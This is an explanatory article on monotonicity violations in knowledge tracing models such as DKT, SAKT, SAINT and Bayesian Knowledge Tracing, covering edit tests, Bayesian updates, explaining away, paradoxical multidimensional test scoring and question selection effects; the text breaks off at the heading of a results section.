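# Monotonicity violations in learned sequence predictors

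## Predicting the next answer from a history, and what monotonicity asks

A sequence predictor reads a time-ordered list of events and estimates how likely a given event is to come next. A monotonicity violation occurs when adding evidence for an outcome to that list lowers the estimated probability of the outcome. Most research on these violations comes from knowledge tracing, which models student learning. In that field, the events are a student's answers and the outcome is a correct answer to the next question.

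In an invented example, a student has answered two questions on adding and subtracting integers, the first correctly and the second incorrectly. A model predicts a 0.62 chance that the student will correctly answer a third question on the same skill. If we add one more correct answer on that skill to the record and change nothing else, the model's prediction for the third question falls to 0.57. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2021) found this pattern with a real student's record in *Consistency and Monotonicity Regularization for Neural Knowledge Tracing*. When they inserted correct answers at random places in the record of a student of a mathematics tutor, a standard neural network lowered its predictions for the questions the student had originally faced. Some drops of this kind are defensible, but a teacher would want a reason for them.

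### The task and three models

A history is a list of pairs (q₁, r₁), (q₂, r₂), and so on, where qᵢ identifies the i-th question and rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Given the pairs so far and the next question qₜ, a knowledge tracing model estimates

P(rₜ = 1 | (q₁, r₁), …, (qₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁), qₜ).

Questions usually carry a tag for the skill they test. Many models receive only the tag, so they cannot distinguish between different questions on the same skill.

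*Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first deep-learning model for the task, a recurrent neural network called DKT. The model processes the history one answer at a time and summarizes it in a vector hₜ. At each step it combines the previous summary with a code xₜ for the new answer, hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b), and converts the result into probabilities, yₜ = σ(V hₜ + c), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector yₜ contains the predicted probability of a correct answer to every question in the dataset, including questions the student has not yet been asked. With M questions, xₜ has 2M entries, one for a right answer and one for a wrong answer to each question, and all but one of them are zero. Training sets the weights W, U and V to make the student's actual answers probable, and the loss at each step uses only the entry of yₜ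 for the question the student meets next. Most later versions use an LSTM, a recurrent unit with gates that control what the summary keeps and drops.

*A Self-Attentive model for Knowledge Tracing* (Pandey and Karypis, 2019) proposed SAKT, which uses attention instead of a running summary. For each prediction, the model weights all the past answers by their relevance to the next question. It computes one vector from the next question (the query) and two from each past question-answer pair (a key and a value). The match between query and key determines how much of the value enters a weighted sum, and a small network turns that sum into a probability. Learned position vectors encode the order of events, and a mask blocks anything that comes after the question. The weights can be very uneven. For one student's question on scale factors, the trained model put 0.99 of the weight on a single wrong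 answer about dividing fractions and almost none on three right answers about probability and circle graphs.

SAINT adapts the Transformer, an attention architecture with an encoder and a decoder. In *Towards an Appropriate Query, Key, and Value Computation for Knowledge Tracing*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2020) fed the sequence of questions, including the next one, to the encoder and the sequence of right and wrong responses to the decoder, which also uses the encoder's output. This separation allowed them to stack several attention layers where SAKT has one, and it raised accuracy on their data by 1.8% over SAKT. With questions and responses separated, changing a wrong answer to a right one changes a single decoder input, whereas adding an answer lengthens both sequences.

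### The data, and the usual score

Three families of public data recur in this literature. ASSISTments is an online mathematics tutor whose questions come from a Massachusetts state test for eighth-graders; its logs circulate in releases from 2009, 2015 and a 2017 competition, the last often under the name ASSISTments Challenge. Statics2011 holds the answers of engineering students in a one-semester course on statics. EdNet is far larger. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *EdNet*, released 131 million logged actions by 784,309 users of Santa, a Korean app that prepares students for the TOEIC test of English, and the part of it known as KT1 consists of plain question-answer pairs. Researchers often work with a sample. The versions that Lee and colleagues used differ a good deal in the length of the histories and in how often students are right:

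| Dataset | Students | Answers | Mean history length | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2015 | 19,840 | 683,801 | 34 | 0.73 |
| ASSISTments Challenge | 1,709 | 942,816 | 552 | 0.37 |
| Statics2011 | 333 | 261,937 | 787 | 0.72 |
| EdNet-KT1 (sample) | 6,000 | 2,051,701 | 342 | 0.63 |

One extra correct answer is obviously a bigger change to a history of 34 answers than to one of 787.

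Different versions of the same dataset can also contain different histories for the same student. Saputra (2026), in *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History*, compared a public copy of the 2009 ASSISTments data with the corrected official release and found that 817 of the 4,148 students present in both had different sequences of answers in the two versions.

The standard score for these models is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gave a higher prediction to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, which *MBP-KT* (2026) writes as P(ŷ_pos > ŷ_neg). Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Published results on the whole of EdNet are often near 0.75 to 0.78, according to *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026). Scores from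 different versions of a dataset are hard to compare. Piech and colleagues reported 0.86 for DKT on their 2009 ASSISTments data, a version with 526,000 answers. The maintainers have since removed duplicated records, and a recurrent model that Saputra trained on the corrected release reached 0.73.

Because AUC depends only on how predictions are ranked, a model can have a higher AUC than another but less accurate probabilities. Saputra's comparison includes Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT), an older method that keeps, for each skill, a running probability that the student has mastered it. With fixed parameters, BKT had a higher AUC than a baseline that predicts each skill's average success rate (0.675 versus 0.623), but its mean squared error was worse.

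### When one history is better than another

Deciding whether a prediction moved the wrong way requires an ordering on histories. An edit inserts one event into a history, deletes one, or flips one answer between right and wrong. A history H′ is at least as favourable as H, written H′ ≽ H, if it can be reached from H by any number of edits that each insert a correct answer, delete a wrong one, or flip a wrong answer to right.

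Each of these favourable edits raises the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, by one for an insertion or deletion and by two for a flip. No series of edits can therefore return to the original history, so ≽ is a partial order. It does not rank every pair of histories. For example, it does not rank getting question A right and then B wrong against getting A wrong and then B right, because the difference is zero in both. Giving more weight to the more recent success requires a separate assumption.

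Monotonicity is then a condition on the model's output f for a fixed later question q:

if H′ ≽ H, then f(H′, q) ≥ f(H, q).

A violation occurs when a prediction moves against the required direction. *Behavioral Testing of Deep Neural Network Knowledge Tracing Models*, by Kim, Shim and colleagues, uses a slightly stronger condition with a strict inequality, so a correct insertion must raise the later predictions. Lee and colleagues also accept predictions that stay the same, as does the condition above.

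Flips add nothing new to the ordering because, as Kim and colleagues note, a flip amounts to a deletion and an insertion at the same place. If changing a wrong answer to a right one lowers a model's prediction, then either deleting the wrong answer or inserting the right one must also lower it, so every flip violation implies a deletion or insertion violation. But an insertion violation need not produce a flip violation, because a larger rise at the deletion can offset the fall at the insertion. A model could therefore pass every flip test while failing many insertion tests.

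Insertions and deletions, unlike flips, shift every later entry, so predictions in the original and edited histories have to be matched by question rather than by position. Suppose a student answered Q1, Q2, Q3 and Q4, and someone inserts one correct answer before Q1 and another between Q3 and Q4. The original questions are now at positions 2, 3, 4 and 6. Matching by position would compare the old prediction for Q4 with the new prediction for Q3, which doesn't test monotonicity. Lee and colleagues instead match each original question to its new position with an order-preserving map σ, here 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 4→6, and require pₜ ≤ p′_σ(t), where p is the prediction in the original history and p′ the prediction in the edited one. After a deletion, they match the remaining questions in the same way. These models use only past entries, so an edit can affect only the predictions that come after it.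 Kim and colleagues therefore make their edit halfway through each history and count violations from there.

### Edits, steps and correlations

An edit test compares two versions of one student's history, at least one of which never happened. People easily confuse it with two other comparisons.

A step comparison uses a student's real history as it grows. It compares the predictions for a question or skill before and after the student gives a new answer, and checks the direction of the change. Yeung and Yeung (2018), in *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization*, used such a comparison to draw attention to DKT's behaviour: one ASSISTments student's predicted chance of success at ordering decimals rose considerably just after the student got a question on that skill wrong. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems With Large Language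 Models for Learner Modelling*, compute the change Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁, check its sign against the student's answer, and report the share of mismatches as the inconsistency rate.

If nothing else happens between the two readings, a step after a correct answer is also an edit, because it inserts that answer at the end of the history. A model that respects the whole ordering never lowers its prediction there. But a model might respond sensibly to each new answer as it arrives and still lower today's prediction when someone adds a success from three weeks ago. Steps also cover only the answers that students happened to give. Each step adds a new question along with the new answer, so the comparison also includes whatever the student learned from attempting the question, whereas a flip keeps the question fixed and changes only the result.

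The other comparison is between different students. For each answer in four datasets, Lee and colleagues computed the share of the same student's earlier answers that were right, then plotted these shares separately for right and wrong answers. The shares tend to be higher for right answers. The researchers take this as a sign that the data are monotonic by nature, and it does make the expectation a reasonable starting point. But the plot shows only a correlation. Able students have good records and go on to answer well, and this would be so even if we learned nothing more about any one of them from an extra right answer.

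*Counterfactual Monotonic Knowledge Tracing for Assessing Students' Dynamic Mastery of Knowledge Concepts* (2023) also notes that when a question needs two skills, a student who gets it wrong may well be better at one of them than another student who gets it right. The paper therefore compares the same student's mastery of each skill with what it would be had the answer been wrong, rather than comparing different students.

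### Why a high AUC does not settle the matter

AUC depends on the model's predictions for the histories in the test set, each paired with the question that actually came next. Edited histories rarely appear in that set, and changing the model's predictions for those that don't has no effect on AUC. AUC is only slightly more sensitive to steps. After a student answers a question on decimals, AUC includes the model's new prediction only for the next question, which may be about fractions. The new prediction for decimals counts only if the next question is also on decimals. Even when the decimals predictions before and after the answer both count, AUC pools them with those of every other student, and a drop of a few hundredths barely changes the ranking.

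A toy model shows that a predictor can rank students perfectly and still violate monotonicity. It starts from 0.9 for students with at least half their past answers right and 0.3 for everyone else, then subtracts 0.01 for each right answer. Suppose it is tested on students with ten past answers each. Some have eight right, and they all get the next question right. The others have two right, and they all get it wrong. The model predicts 0.82 for the first group and 0.28 for the second, so its AUC is 1 because it separates strong students from weak ones. But adding one more correct answer to any student's history lowers the prediction, to 0.81 or 0.27.

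Real models are much less extreme, but the same gap appears in them. Kim and colleagues trained DKT, SAKT and SAINT on seven datasets. The models' average AUCs were within 0.004 of one another, but their pass rates for insertions, the share of tested predictions that moved in the expected direction, differed by about seven percentage points between the best and the worst.

### What depends on these predictions

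Piech and colleagues envisioned a tutor that would skip material predicted to be too easy and delay material predicted to be too hard. Many tutoring systems now let a student stop practising a skill and move on once the model's output for that skill reaches a threshold. The familiar threshold of 0.95 comes from BKT, which estimates the probability that the student has mastered the skill. DKT and its successors instead predict the next answer, so the same threshold can have very different effects. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) found that 89% of student-skill sequences in ASSISTments data reached a threshold of 0.80 under BKT, compared with 11% under DKT.

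Under such a rule, a violation can lead the tutor to assign more of the same practice to a student just short of the threshold, because the prediction drops after a correct answer. Smoothing reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Meng and colleagues give each new neural prediction a weight of 0.3 and the previous signal a weight of 0.7, so a prediction that is 0.05 too low lowers the signal by 0.015. The extra practice may also be wasted. *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (2025) recounts that cutting back on over-practice in a geometry tutor reduced the time students spent without reducing what they learned.

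## When a correct answer should raise the prediction, and when it should not

A drop in the prediction after a correct answer wastes a student's time only if the drop is a mistake. Whether it is a mistake depends on how students learn and how their questions were selected. The easiest place to start is a model small enough that we can calculate the accurate prediction by hand.

### The update in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing

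*Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) described Bayesian Knowledge Tracing in a tutor for the programming language Lisp. The model tracked several hundred small programming rules as skills, each either learned or unlearned. It updated the probability that a student had learned a rule after every step that called for that rule.

The calculation needs the current mastery estimate m and three rates. The slip rate s is the chance that a student who has the skill answers wrongly. The guess rate g is the chance that a student without the skill answers correctly, and the learning rate λ is the chance that such a student picks the skill up at one attempt. (A fourth parameter sets m before the first question.) The predicted chance of success is

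p = m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g = g + (1 − s − g)m.

With m = 0.5, s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, this gives 0.55. Now suppose the student answers correctly. Bayes' rule weighs the two explanations of the answer, knowledge and luck, and gives

m⁺ = m(1 − s)/p = 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.818.

The student may also have learned something from the attempt, so with λ = 0.1 the estimate rises again, to m⁺ + λ(1 − m⁺) ≈ 0.836. The next prediction is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.836 ≈ 0.785. After a wrong answer, Bayes' rule would have given ms/(1 − p) = 0.05/0.45 ≈ 0.111. Learning would have raised that to 0.2, and the prediction would have fallen to 0.34.

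A correct answer multiplies the odds of mastery, m/(1 − m), by (1 − s)/g, which is 4.5 here. A wrong answer multiplies them by s/(1 − g), which is one eighth here. Correct answers raise the odds and wrong answers lower them exactly when 1 − s > g, that is, when students who have the skill succeed more often than students who lack it.

### Fitted models that reward mistakes

An unconstrained fit to data can produce slip and guess rates that break this condition. Baker, Corbett and Aleven (2008), in *More Accurate Student Modeling through Contextual Estimation of Slip and Guess Probabilities*, called a model degenerate if a correct answer fails to raise its estimate of learning, and they required both rates to stay below one half. Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, found the exact boundary by looking for the values of m that an answer leaves unchanged.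 When s + g > 1, a wrong answer raises the mastery estimate, and a correct answer lowers it unless m is below gλ/(s + g − 1), where the learning step raises the estimate by more than the correct answer lowers it.

Such a model's predictions can still look normal. With s = 0.5, g = 0.7 and λ = 0.1, a correct answer lowers the mastery estimate m from 0.5 to 0.475 but raises the predicted chance of success from 0.600 to 0.605. The model has in effect swapped its labels, so "mastered" now names the state in which students do worse. An edit test that checks only predictions could miss this, and a tutor that waits for the mastery estimate to reach 0.95 would hold back the students who answer well.

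A fit can produce such values when students learn in some way the model doesn't allow for. In *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) distinguished this problem, in which the best-fitting parameters contradict their intended meaning, from an older worry that several parameter sets predict the same answers. They showed that, under mild conditions, the data determine a single set. Van de Sande's algebra shows one way the best-fitting set can still contradict its intended meaning. Averaged over many students, the model's predicted success at the j-th attempt follows the curve 1 − s − A(1 − λ)ʲ, with A = (1 − s − g)(1 − m₀), where m₀ is the starting estimate. If a class does well on its first attempts at a skill and worse later, the curve that fits best has a negative A, which forces s + g above 1. A course that puts its easy questions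 first could produce that pattern even if no student forgot anything.

### Learning and forgetting separate the edits

Even with sensible parameters, an accurate model can break the ordering of histories, because students can learn from an attempt as well as show what they know. Consider a weaker student with m = 0.2 and a tutor that teaches well, with λ = 0.3 and the slip and guess rates as before. A wrong answer cuts the mastery estimate to 0.03, but the learning step then raises it to about 0.32, which is higher than before the attempt. The prediction also rises, from 0.34 to about 0.42.

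In van de Sande's analysis, a wrong answer raises any mastery estimate below λ(1 − g)/(1 − g − s), which is about 0.34 for this tutor. At λ = 0.1 the threshold falls to 0.11, so the effect occurs mainly when the student is weak and the lesson is effective. If λ exceeded 1 − s/(1 − g), or 0.875 here, every wrong answer would raise the estimate, but van de Sande rules out such values. The rise that Yeung and Yeung reported after a mistake on ordering decimals could in principle be an example of this effect.

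Deleting that wrong answer from the record returns the prediction from 0.42 to 0.34, although deleting a wrong answer is supposed to be a favourable edit. The drop is correct under the model's assumptions, because the deletion also removes a lesson. Changing the weak student's answer to a correct one keeps the lesson and raises the prediction from 0.42 to 0.67.

Flips are safe here only because the model assumes students learn equally from right and wrong answers. If the tutor follows each mistake with a full worked explanation, λ might be 0.6 after a wrong answer and 0.1 after a right one. The same weak student would then end with a mastery estimate of 0.61 after a mistake and 0.58 after a success. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that students can learn from mistakes, but they treat this as an exception to the behaviour they test for.

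Forgetting can cause the opposite problem, in which a correct answer lowers the prediction. Corbett and Anderson's model assumes that a learned rule is never forgotten. Suppose instead that a student has a chance φ = 0.1 of losing the skill at each step, with λ still at 0.1. For a strong student with m = 0.95, the predicted chance of success is 0.865. A correct answer first raises the mastery estimate to 0.988, but one step of forgetting then lowers it to 0.891, and the prediction falls to 0.824. In this model, any correct answer lowers an estimate that starts above roughly 0.875. An estimate that starts below that value approaches it over an unbroken run of correct answers but never passes it, so a tutor that required 0.95 would never let the student move on.

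The drop from 0.865 to 0.824 is accurate if the extra question took up extra time in which the student could forget. But when someone inserts an answer between two events that happened a minute apart, no extra time has passed, and a model that measures time by counting steps lowers its prediction to account for forgetting that never occurred. Flipping an existing answer from wrong to correct avoids this problem because both versions of the history have the same length. In this example, the flip raises the prediction from 0.664 to 0.824.

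### A general condition

Real students can have a skill to different degrees. Suppose a skill has several levels, from low to high, and the model's belief is a probability distribution over them. We then need to define "higher belief", and the obvious definition is too weak.

Suppose one student has a 0.6 chance of being at the middle level and a 0.4 chance of being at the top. Another has chances of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 of being at the bottom, middle and top. The first student is at least as likely as the second to be at or above any given level. Both then correctly answer a question that only students at the middle and top levels can solve. The first student's chance of being at the top stays at 0.4, but the second's rises to 0.57 because the correct answer rules out the bottom level, so the second student now ranks higher.

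The monotone likelihood ratio order prevents such reversals. One belief ranks above another in this order if the ratio of their probabilities never falls as the level rises. The two students above fail this test because the ratio rises from 0 to 2 and then falls to 1. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) used likelihood ratios to characterise when one piece of news is more favourable than another. In one of its applications, good news about a firm's prospects always raises the firm's share price. For a single answer, the requirement is that students at higher levels are at least as likely to get the question right. If that holds, a correct answer leads to a higher belief than a wrong one, whatever the model believed beforehand.

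The requirement is hard to weaken. As *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior* recounts, Milgrom also proved that if the strict form of the likelihood ratio property fails, there is some prior belief and some pair of signals for which the higher signal does not lead to the higher belief. The paper adds that for any prior that is bounded and not already certain, there is a way of generating signals, with several natural properties, under which a lower signal leads to the higher belief, so choosing such a prior cannot by itself guarantee monotonicity.

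A student's level may change from one answer to the next, so the model is a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden level moves by chance at each step and produces an answer. The known results use a property of matrices called total positivity of order 2, or TP2. *Opportunistic Advertisement Scheduling in Live Social Media* (2016) defines a matrix as TP2 if every 2 × 2 determinant taken from its rows and columns, in their original order, is zero or positive. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) states that a larger observation leads to a larger belief if and only if the matrix linking levels to observations is TP2. *When to look at a noisy Markov chain in sequential decision making* (2012) shows that beliefs that start in the right order keep it through later updates if the matrix of movements between levels is TP2.

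For Bayesian Knowledge Tracing with forgetting, each matrix has only one determinant to check. The answer matrix has rows (1 − g, g) and (s, 1 − s), with determinant 1 − s − g. The movement matrix has rows (1 − λ, λ) and (φ, 1 − φ), with determinant 1 − λ − φ. The theory therefore reduces to two inequalities, s + g ≤ 1 and λ + φ ≤ 1. Van de Sande derived the same bound on s and g from fixed points.

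These results justify the flip test for a single skill. Changing a wrong answer to a right one raises the belief at that point, every later update preserves the advantage, and a higher belief means a higher predicted chance of success. But the argument applies only when both histories have the same sequence of movements. It doesn't cover insertions and deletions, which change the number of steps, or explanations given only after mistakes, which make the movement matrix depend on the answer.

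### Two skills and one question

All of this assumes that the levels can be ranked in a single order. When there are two skills, a correct answer can lower an accurate prediction even if students learn nothing, forget nothing and never slip or guess.

A correct answer can lower the prediction for another question. Suppose skills A and B are independent, each with probability 0.5, and a student solves a question that can be solved with either skill. This rules out only one of the four equally likely combinations, the one with neither skill, so the probability of B rises to two thirds. The student then solves a question that requires A. The student must therefore have A, which is enough to explain the first correct answer, so the probability of B falls back to 0.5, as does the prediction for a question that requires B.

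Statisticians call this explaining away. Once one cause of an event is known, the event is weaker evidence for its other causes. This also happens when an answer is flipped from wrong to right. If the student had got the A question wrong, only B could have explained the earlier success, and the probability of B would have been 1, so the flip halves the prediction for B. Failures on questions that need both skills have a similar effect. If a student fails a question that needs A and B, a later success on a question that needs only A indicates that the student lacks B.

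A short formula covers these cases. Suppose the student's knowledge is fixed, and let a and b be the chances of success on two questions as functions of that knowledge. Given the history so far, a correct answer to the first question changes the predicted chance of success on the second by

Cov(a, b)/E(a),

where the covariance and the mean run over everything the history leaves open about the student. If the two questions are identical, the covariance is a variance and cannot be negative, so a correct answer never lowers the accurate prediction for the same question. On a single ladder, both chances rise with the level, and the covariance again cannot be negative. With two skills it can be. After the success on the either-skill question, A and B have a covariance of −1/9, and dividing by the 2/3 chance of success on the A question gives the drop of one sixth.

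The size of the effect depends on how noisy the answers are and how strongly the skills are correlated. With a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2 on every question, the probability of B falls only from 0.62 to 0.54. If the skills also have a correlation of 0.6, success on A raises the probability of B from 0.73 to 0.78. In a course on one subject, where skills tend to be correlated, evidence of general ability should therefore often outweigh explaining away. Kim and colleagues concede an exception for unrelated subjects, which may compete for a student's time, and this competition is another source of negative covariance.

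Bayesian Knowledge Tracing in its usual form can't make any of these inferences because it tracks each skill separately, but a neural network that takes the answers to all the questions together as input can. Some apparent violations in a network could therefore reflect information that the older model doesn't use.

### Correct answers that lower a test score

Test theorists found the same effect before knowledge tracing researchers did, and debated it as a question of fairness. Item response theory estimates a person's ability from test answers, and its multidimensional form estimates several abilities at once. In the common "compensatory" models, the chance of solving a question rises with a weighted sum of the abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Hooker, Finkelman and Schwartzman (2009), in *Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, showed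 that a correct answer can lower the estimate of one of the abilities, and that this is certain to occur in compensatory models scored by maximum likelihood, which picks the abilities that make the observed answers most probable. They questioned whether these methods are suitable for high-stakes tests.

*Prevalence and Magnitude of Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (Finkelman, Hooker and Wang, 2010) constructs an example in which two candidates give identical answers to five questions. Both are then estimated at 0.11 on ability 1 and −0.08 on ability 2. The sixth question is hard and depends almost entirely on ability 2. The candidate who gets it right moves to 0.00 and 0.32, and the one who gets it wrong moves to 0.24 and −0.56. The right answer is evidence of a strong ability 2, which suggests that the candidate's earlier mistakes on fairly easy questions came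 from a weak ability 1. If the pass marks are 0.10 on ability 1 and −0.60 on ability 2, the candidate with the wrong answer passes and the other fails.

The same researchers then looked at real test results from 7,500 fifth-graders learning English, who received one score for reading and writing and another for listening. They searched for students who had failed but would have passed if some of their right answers were changed to wrong ones. Jordan and Spiess (2018) report in *A New Explanation and Proof of the Paradoxical Scoring Results* that the share of such students on the listening score was between 4% and 20%, depending on the pass mark. Those figures assume that the two abilities are uncorrelated. Assuming a correlation of 0.4 or 0.8 removed most but not all of the cases, much as it does in the example with skills A and B.

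Jordan and Spiess also corrected a rule from the original paper for finding the questions responsible. The rule picks the question that gives an ability the least relative weight and predicts that success on it will lower the estimate of that ability. This is true with two abilities and false with three. Their counterexample uses four questions with graded scores:

| Question | Weights on abilities 1, 2 and 3 | Change in the three estimates per extra point |
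|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 3 | +1.0, −1.8, +0.5 |
| 2 | 5, 3, 1 | +0.5, −0.5, 0 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 4 | −0.5, +0.8, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | −1.5, +2.7, −0.5 |

It is hard to guess from a question's weights which ability estimates a better score will raise. Question 1 gives ability 1 the least relative weight, yet a better score on it raises the estimate of ability 1. Question 3 depends mostly on ability 3, but a better score on it leaves that ability's estimate unchanged. Question 4 draws equally on all three abilities, and a better score on it lowers the estimates of two of them.

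The effect also appears in predictions. An extra point on question 4 raises the predicted score on that question by about two thirds of a point, as the covariance formula would suggest, but lowers the predicted score on question 1 by a third of a point. Ordinary maximum likelihood scoring doesn't satisfy the assumption in *Counterfactual Monotonic Knowledge Tracing for Assessing Students' Dynamic Mastery of Knowledge Concepts* that a right answer leaves the student's mastery of every skill in the question at least as high as a wrong answer would.

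Jordan and Spiess replaced the faulty rule with a result that treats each question as an arrow whose direction shows its weights. If a plane through the origin contains one arrow and has all the others on one side, then adding that question either leaves every ability estimate unchanged or raises some and lowers others, whichever answer the person gives. Every compensatory test with positive weights has at least as many such questions as it has abilities.

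Researchers disagree about whether this makes the scoring unfair. In *On Compensation in Multidimensional Response Modeling*, van der Linden (2011) denied that there is a paradox. He argued that any model with several parameters and suitably monotone likelihoods trades one estimate off against another, and that the impression of unfairness needs explaining rather than the result. In *A Note on Explaining Away and Paradoxical Results*, van Rijn and Rijmen (2012) identified the effect as an instance of explaining away. Jordan and Spiess note that others regard it as a by-product of precise estimation, so attempts to remove it would also reduce precision. Jordan and Spiess find this insufficient, since part of what people mean by a fair test is that it rewards right answers.

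The two camps are partly answering different questions. The defence shows that the estimate makes good use of the evidence, but not that a candidate should fail because of a correct answer. A rule that allows this gives well-informed candidates a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Finkelman and colleagues suggest that the problem matters much less if the scores are used only for diagnosis, which is about right.

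### Who gets the easy questions

So far we have treated the questions as if they were chosen at random. In a real course, a teacher or a program chooses them, and the choice can be evidence about the student.

In a hypothetical class, half the students are strong and half are weak. A teacher who knows which are which gives an easy review question to 10% of the strong students and 80% of the weak ones. Strong students get it right 95% of the time and weak students 80%. On a later test question, strong students have a 90% chance of being right and weak students 50%. A forecaster who sees only the answers should predict a 0.83 chance of success on the test question for a student who got no review question, 0.55 for one who got it right, and 0.51 for one who got it wrong. Inserting a correct answer lowers the accurate prediction by 0.28 because being given the review question suggests that a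 student is weak, and answering it correctly barely offsets that. Flipping the review answer from wrong to right still raises the prediction, as expected.

Corbett and Anderson's data show something similar. Their tutor gave 25 students 40 required exercises and then remedial ones, 23 on average, until the mastery estimate for every rule reached 0.95. The number of exercises correlated at −0.44 with performance on the final quiz, and at −0.52 in an earlier study. If the estimates had been right, students who needed many exercises should have done as well as those who needed few. One explanation the researchers gave is that the tutor used the same parameters for everyone. When they fitted the better and worse quiz-takers separately, the better group had a higher chance of knowing a rule at the start (0.63 against 0.49) and a slightly higher learning rate (0.53 against 0.48). A long run of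 practice was therefore a sign of weakness that the estimate didn't reflect. But remedial exercises follow mistakes, so the correlation can't show that the extra successes were themselves a bad sign.

Selection justifies a lower prediction only when the choice of question depends on something outside the model's input, such as a teacher's judgement, a placement test, or old answers no longer included in the input. If a tutor chooses each question based only on answers in the input, strong and weak students with the same history are equally likely to get it. The probability of the choice then cancels out of Bayes' rule, so the choice adds no information about the student.

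Even changing an answer from wrong to right can mislead when the choice of later questions depends on what the teacher knows about the student. Suppose a teacher gives a review question to everyone who missed Monday's question and, among those who got it right, only to students the teacher knows to be weak. If we take the record of a student who missed Monday's question and then had the review, and change only Monday's answer to right, the record now describes a student the teacher knew to be weak, so an accurate prediction should go down.

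Rich Caruana and colleagues described a similar case in medicine in 2015. Models trained on the records of pneumonia patients predicted that those who also had asthma were less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals considered these patients high-risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to treat at home would have withheld the care that was keeping these patients alive.

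### Which violations are mistakes

The table shows when an accurate prediction can fall after a favourable edit. Every row assumes that students who have a skill succeed more often than those who lack it. The row on forgetting also assumes that λ + φ is at most 1.

| Situation | Wrong answer flipped to right | Right answer inserted | Wrong answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill, fixed knowledge | cannot fall | cannot fall | cannot fall |
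| One skill, every attempt teaches equally | cannot fall | cannot fall | can fall |
| One skill, mistakes teach more | can fall | cannot fall | can fall |
| One skill, learning and forgetting | cannot fall | can fall | can fall |
| Questions that involve several skills | can fall | can fall | can fall |
| Questions chosen on grounds outside the record | can fall | can fall | can fall |

A drop in the prediction is easiest to recognise as an error when the table leaves few other explanations. Suppose the course software picks questions from recorded answers, and a model lowers its prediction for a question after someone changes an earlier answer to that same question from wrong to right. If only one skill is involved, the only other explanation is that students learn more from wrong answers than from right ones, so a large drop is almost certainly a fault in the model. A drop after an insertion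 on the same skill, like the one from 0.62 to 0.57 in the integer example, is less clearly an error because forgetting could explain it. But the student would have to forget fast enough to cancel the evidence of a correct answer, which is plausible when the prediction is already near the top and much less so at 0.62.

In other cases a violation may be accurate, but showing this would require evidence that real students with the extra correct answer went on to do worse than similar students without it. For many edited histories, no real students have matching records. A tutor could create such records by giving the extra question to students at random, which would also remove the effect of selection.

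An accurate violation can still be a bad basis for a decision, for two reasons. In the pneumonia and review question cases, the prediction holds only while people keep assigning care or practice as they did before. A school that cut review questions because students who receive them do badly would repeat the hospital's mistake. The second reason applies to the test scores, where the inference is about the candidate and may be sound but doesn't suit every use. A tutor choosing the next exercise can use a lower estimate of skill B to direct practice to the skill the student hasn't yet shown. But if the same estimate goes on a certificate, the candidate loses credit for answering a question correctly.

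## Inserting, deleting and flipping answers in real histories

Researchers look for mistaken drops by editing real students' records and running a trained model on both versions. They need only the model's predictions, so the same test works on any architecture. The results depend a good deal on which edits they try and how they count the changes.

### The procedure

The tester freezes a trained model's weights and picks a history that the model did not see in training. The tester then chooses a position and an edit, and runs the model once on the original history and once on the edited one. Nothing else may differ between the two runs. Many networks train with dropout, which randomly switches off units at each step, and leaving it on during the test makes predictions differ even between two runs on the same history. If a model reads only the last 200 answers and the history already fills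 that space, inserting an answer also pushes out the oldest one, so the test measures the combined effect of both changes.

After both runs, the tester pairs each later question in the original history with the same question in the edited history and subtracts the old prediction from the new one. Whether the prediction passes depends on the sign of the difference.

In an invented example, a student has answered eight questions on fractions and decimals. The tester inserts a correct answer on fractions just before the fifth question. This moves the last four questions one position later and cannot change the predictions for the first four.

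| Question | Skill | New position | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q5 | fractions | 6 | 0.610 | 0.655 | +0.045 |
| Q6 | decimals | 7 | 0.540 | 0.536 | −0.004 |
| Q7 | fractions | 8 | 0.660 | 0.678 | +0.018 |
| Q8 | decimals | 9 | 0.580 | 0.577 | −0.003 |

Two of the four predictions rose, so the pass rate is 50%. The average change is +0.014, and both violations are tiny and concern decimals. Another model's predictions for the same four questions might change by +0.001, +0.002, −0.120 and +0.001. Its pass rate would be 75%, but its average change would be −0.029, and the big drop would be on fractions, the skill in which the student has just gained a success. A tutor would be safer using the first model, despite its lower pass rate.

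A full test repeats this for many histories. The tester can pool all the predictions, which gives students with long histories the most weight, or compute a rate for each history and average the rates. An edit can also involve more than one answer. Lee and colleagues define their deletion rule for a random set of correct answers, or a random set of wrong ones, and require every remaining prediction to move in the same direction. They use these edits in a training penalty, but the rule would work equally well as a test.

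### Three networks on seven datasets

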